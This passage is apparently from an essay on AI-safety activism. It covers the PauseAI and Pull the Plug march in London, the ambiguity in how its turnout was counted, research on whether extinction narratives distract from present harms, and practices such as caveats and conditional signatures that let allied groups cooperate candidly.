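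PauseAI put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

The groups took care to stay distinct. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, set up a separate sign-up page and kept separate demands. PauseAI handed out placards in its own colors, and its press release described each group's aims in a separate entry, much as the communiqué did. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global organization, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." Fournes listed safety, labor, art and other concerns, and said everyone had reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

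Some marchers seem to have wanted something other than a pause. A musician told Transformer that the authorities should license legitimate uses of AI. A group of illustrators brought a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a case against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned AI. The organizers had kept their identities separate, but the headcount included everyone. Nobody surveyed the crowd, so a politician who read that 300 people had demanded a pause couldn't know how many of them wanted one.

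One marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone was glad to walk with people who wanted to prevent that, but thought most of the speeches were generally hostile to large technology companies. In the discussion afterwards, three of the six people at the marcher's table were mainly worried about extinction, yet the summary listed extinction as the first of many concerns. Another table reported agreeing that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The marcher didn't blame PauseAI and might join another of its protests, but probably not one organized with a group they disliked.

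The organizers were happier. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that the two sets of concerns needn't be "played out against each other". PauseAI UK later called the march a great success in bringing together historically opposed interests, and said the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. When a reader inferred that only about 150 people had come to demand a pause, Miller replied that this was probably a bit low, since many had come for both groups, and that the figure of 300 was highly uncertain. Miller answered the question well, but few people who had seen the original figure would have read his reply.

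A group's message can be distinct but inaccurate. PauseAI's press release also included the claim that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50% if companies build superintelligence. The 2023 survey of AI researchers doesn't support that claim. Their median estimate was 5%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers weren't asked to assume that anyone would build superintelligence.

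### Do worries about AI compete?

Before the march, one safety advocate had explained why such a coalition might not help. In this advocate's experience, when even people at AI companies hear about superintelligence, they tend to picture a more competent chatbot instead of something that could outmaneuver its human opponents. Talking about unrelated present-day harms makes this confusion worse. More supporters would be enough if campaigners already had an effective policy that politicians might pass. But the policies this advocate thinks would help are drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips, and nobody will adopt them without understanding the danger.

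Others think concern about AI's present harms will lead people to worry about extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that worrying about today's problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who campaigns mainly about extinction, thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Leicht fears that a popular movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up abandoning the issue of extinction. McCoy answers that politicians will listen to whichever groups organize, so safety advocates who stay out of politics will lose anyway.

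Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, publishing their plans in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

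This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about individual people, but only indirect evidence about the London objection, which concerns the opposite effect. It does suggest that people can worry more about one subject without worrying less about another. But Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. A strong worry may be hard to displace, while a weaker and less familiar one could fade when speakers keep talking about jobs and data centers. The experiments also measured concern, whereas the safety advocate was worried about understanding. Someone can become more alarmed about AI without understanding any better what a superintelligence would be.

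Institutions also face limits that survey respondents don't. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee with little time may have to choose one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) usefully breaks the distraction argument into three questions: whether each supposed effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the fear of it, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment.

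The same questions help with the London march. Speakers spent time on other subjects because PauseAI had partners, but without those partners the crowd would probably have been smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PauseAI alone would have drawn 75 people and talked only about superintelligence, while the joint march drew 300 and gave the subject a third of the speaking time. If we multiply the number of listeners by the share of speaking time, superintelligence gets 300 × 1/3 = 100 at the joint march and 75 at the smaller one. With these crowds, the joint march does better on this measure as long as superintelligence gets more than a quarter of the time. The measure assumes that each minute of a short speech surrounded by other subjects is as clear as a minute of a long one, which the safety advocate would deny.

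A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear a talk about present harms, a talk about superintelligence, or both. A few weeks later, researchers could ask them to explain what superintelligence means and to divide a limited budget among several AI policies. If people who heard both talks understood superintelligence as well as those who heard only the superintelligence talk, and gave as much money to policies addressing it, the London objection would be much weaker.

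### What candor costs

Allies who want to cooperate without misleading people have several practices to choose from, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Practice | Main cost | Whom it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a caveat after signing | An hour of the signer's time | Readers who look the signer up | People who saw only the headline |
| Separate statements before a shared demand | A longer text, and opponents who quote its most alarming part | Legislators, journalists and the allies themselves | Statements with thousands of signers |
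| Refusing tactical self-censorship | Access to some officials and partners | The public, and experts who thought they were alone | Speakers who exaggerate |
| Conditional signatures | More work for organizers, and perhaps fewer names | Signers, and anyone who counts them | Lists where every signer sets her own terms |
| Full answers to direct questions | Nothing until someone asks, then possibly a vote | People who can question the speaker | People who don't know what to ask |

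PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* bans "tactical self-censorship", which it describes as hiding how worried one is, or not pushing for policies one thinks necessary, for fear of losing credibility. It says that some other organizations do this but PauseAI can't, because if everyone did, "no-one is left to speak the truth." A policy like this would have helped the legislator who was trying to estimate how many experts want a halt. Not every group has to adopt it, since even a few frank groups can show other experts that they aren't alone.

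The rule doesn't oblige members to say everything they think. PauseAI also tells them to stay out of party politics and offer no opinions on subjects other than AI. Because it has published these limits, nobody should infer a position from its silence about taxes, for example. In its strategy, PauseAI also warns members not to say that AI will take over or predict when AGI will arrive, since nobody can know the future. That is a sensible precaution, because a group that forbids understating the danger could easily get into the habit of overstating it.

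PauseAI UK uses its name as a further safeguard. Its staff say they often have short-term incentives to water down their message, and are glad that the name commits them to a strong stance. The name also avoids the problem with Schneier's caveat, because news stories usually include an organization's name. Politicians who work with PauseAI on a modest measure are therefore unlikely to be surprised that it wants a pause.

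Being open about disagreements doesn't prevent practical cooperation. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. They could agree with that complaint without wanting a pause, and they could tell from the group's name that the organizers wanted one. But the group's access is still modest. Two months later it held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation, and Miller recalled that two members of Parliament and one lord came. It is unclear whether a group with a milder name would have drawn more.

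People who agree with a text but distrust how others will present it could sign conditionally. A signer could require the organizers to print her reservation beside her name, or to ask her again before changing the title. The second condition would have given Schneier a chance to withdraw when the Center for AI Safety retitled the page he had signed. Organizers couldn't manage hundreds of individual conditions, but they could offer every signer the same few choices. For example, signers of a sentence calling AI a serious danger could tick a box to show whether they also support a permanent ban, a temporary pause, mandatory testing or none of these.

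If 100 experts signed a statement of concern about AI and the organizers reported that 20 wanted a ban, 35 wanted a pause, 40 wanted only testing and 5 chose none of these, a legislator would know that all 100 were worried and that 55 wanted development to stop at least temporarily. The breakdown would be short enough to fit in a newspaper article. The organizers would have to accept that an opponent could truthfully write "Only one in five experts backs AI ban". Some signers might also leave the question blank, which should count as no answer rather than as opposition.

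Answering direct questions fully is the practice that takes the least effort, but it can damage a coalition if allies find the answers disloyal. Ana, Ben and Cleo could avoid this by agreeing before the hearing that they will each answer for themselves and that nobody will punish the others for it. They could also tell one another what they plan to ask for next, which would show them some of the places where their disagreement could reappear, as Stix and Maas warned. For example, Cleo might learn that Ana intends to campaign for a ban as soon as the accident-reporting law passes. Cleo could then prepare her reply or decide to ask for the law on her own.
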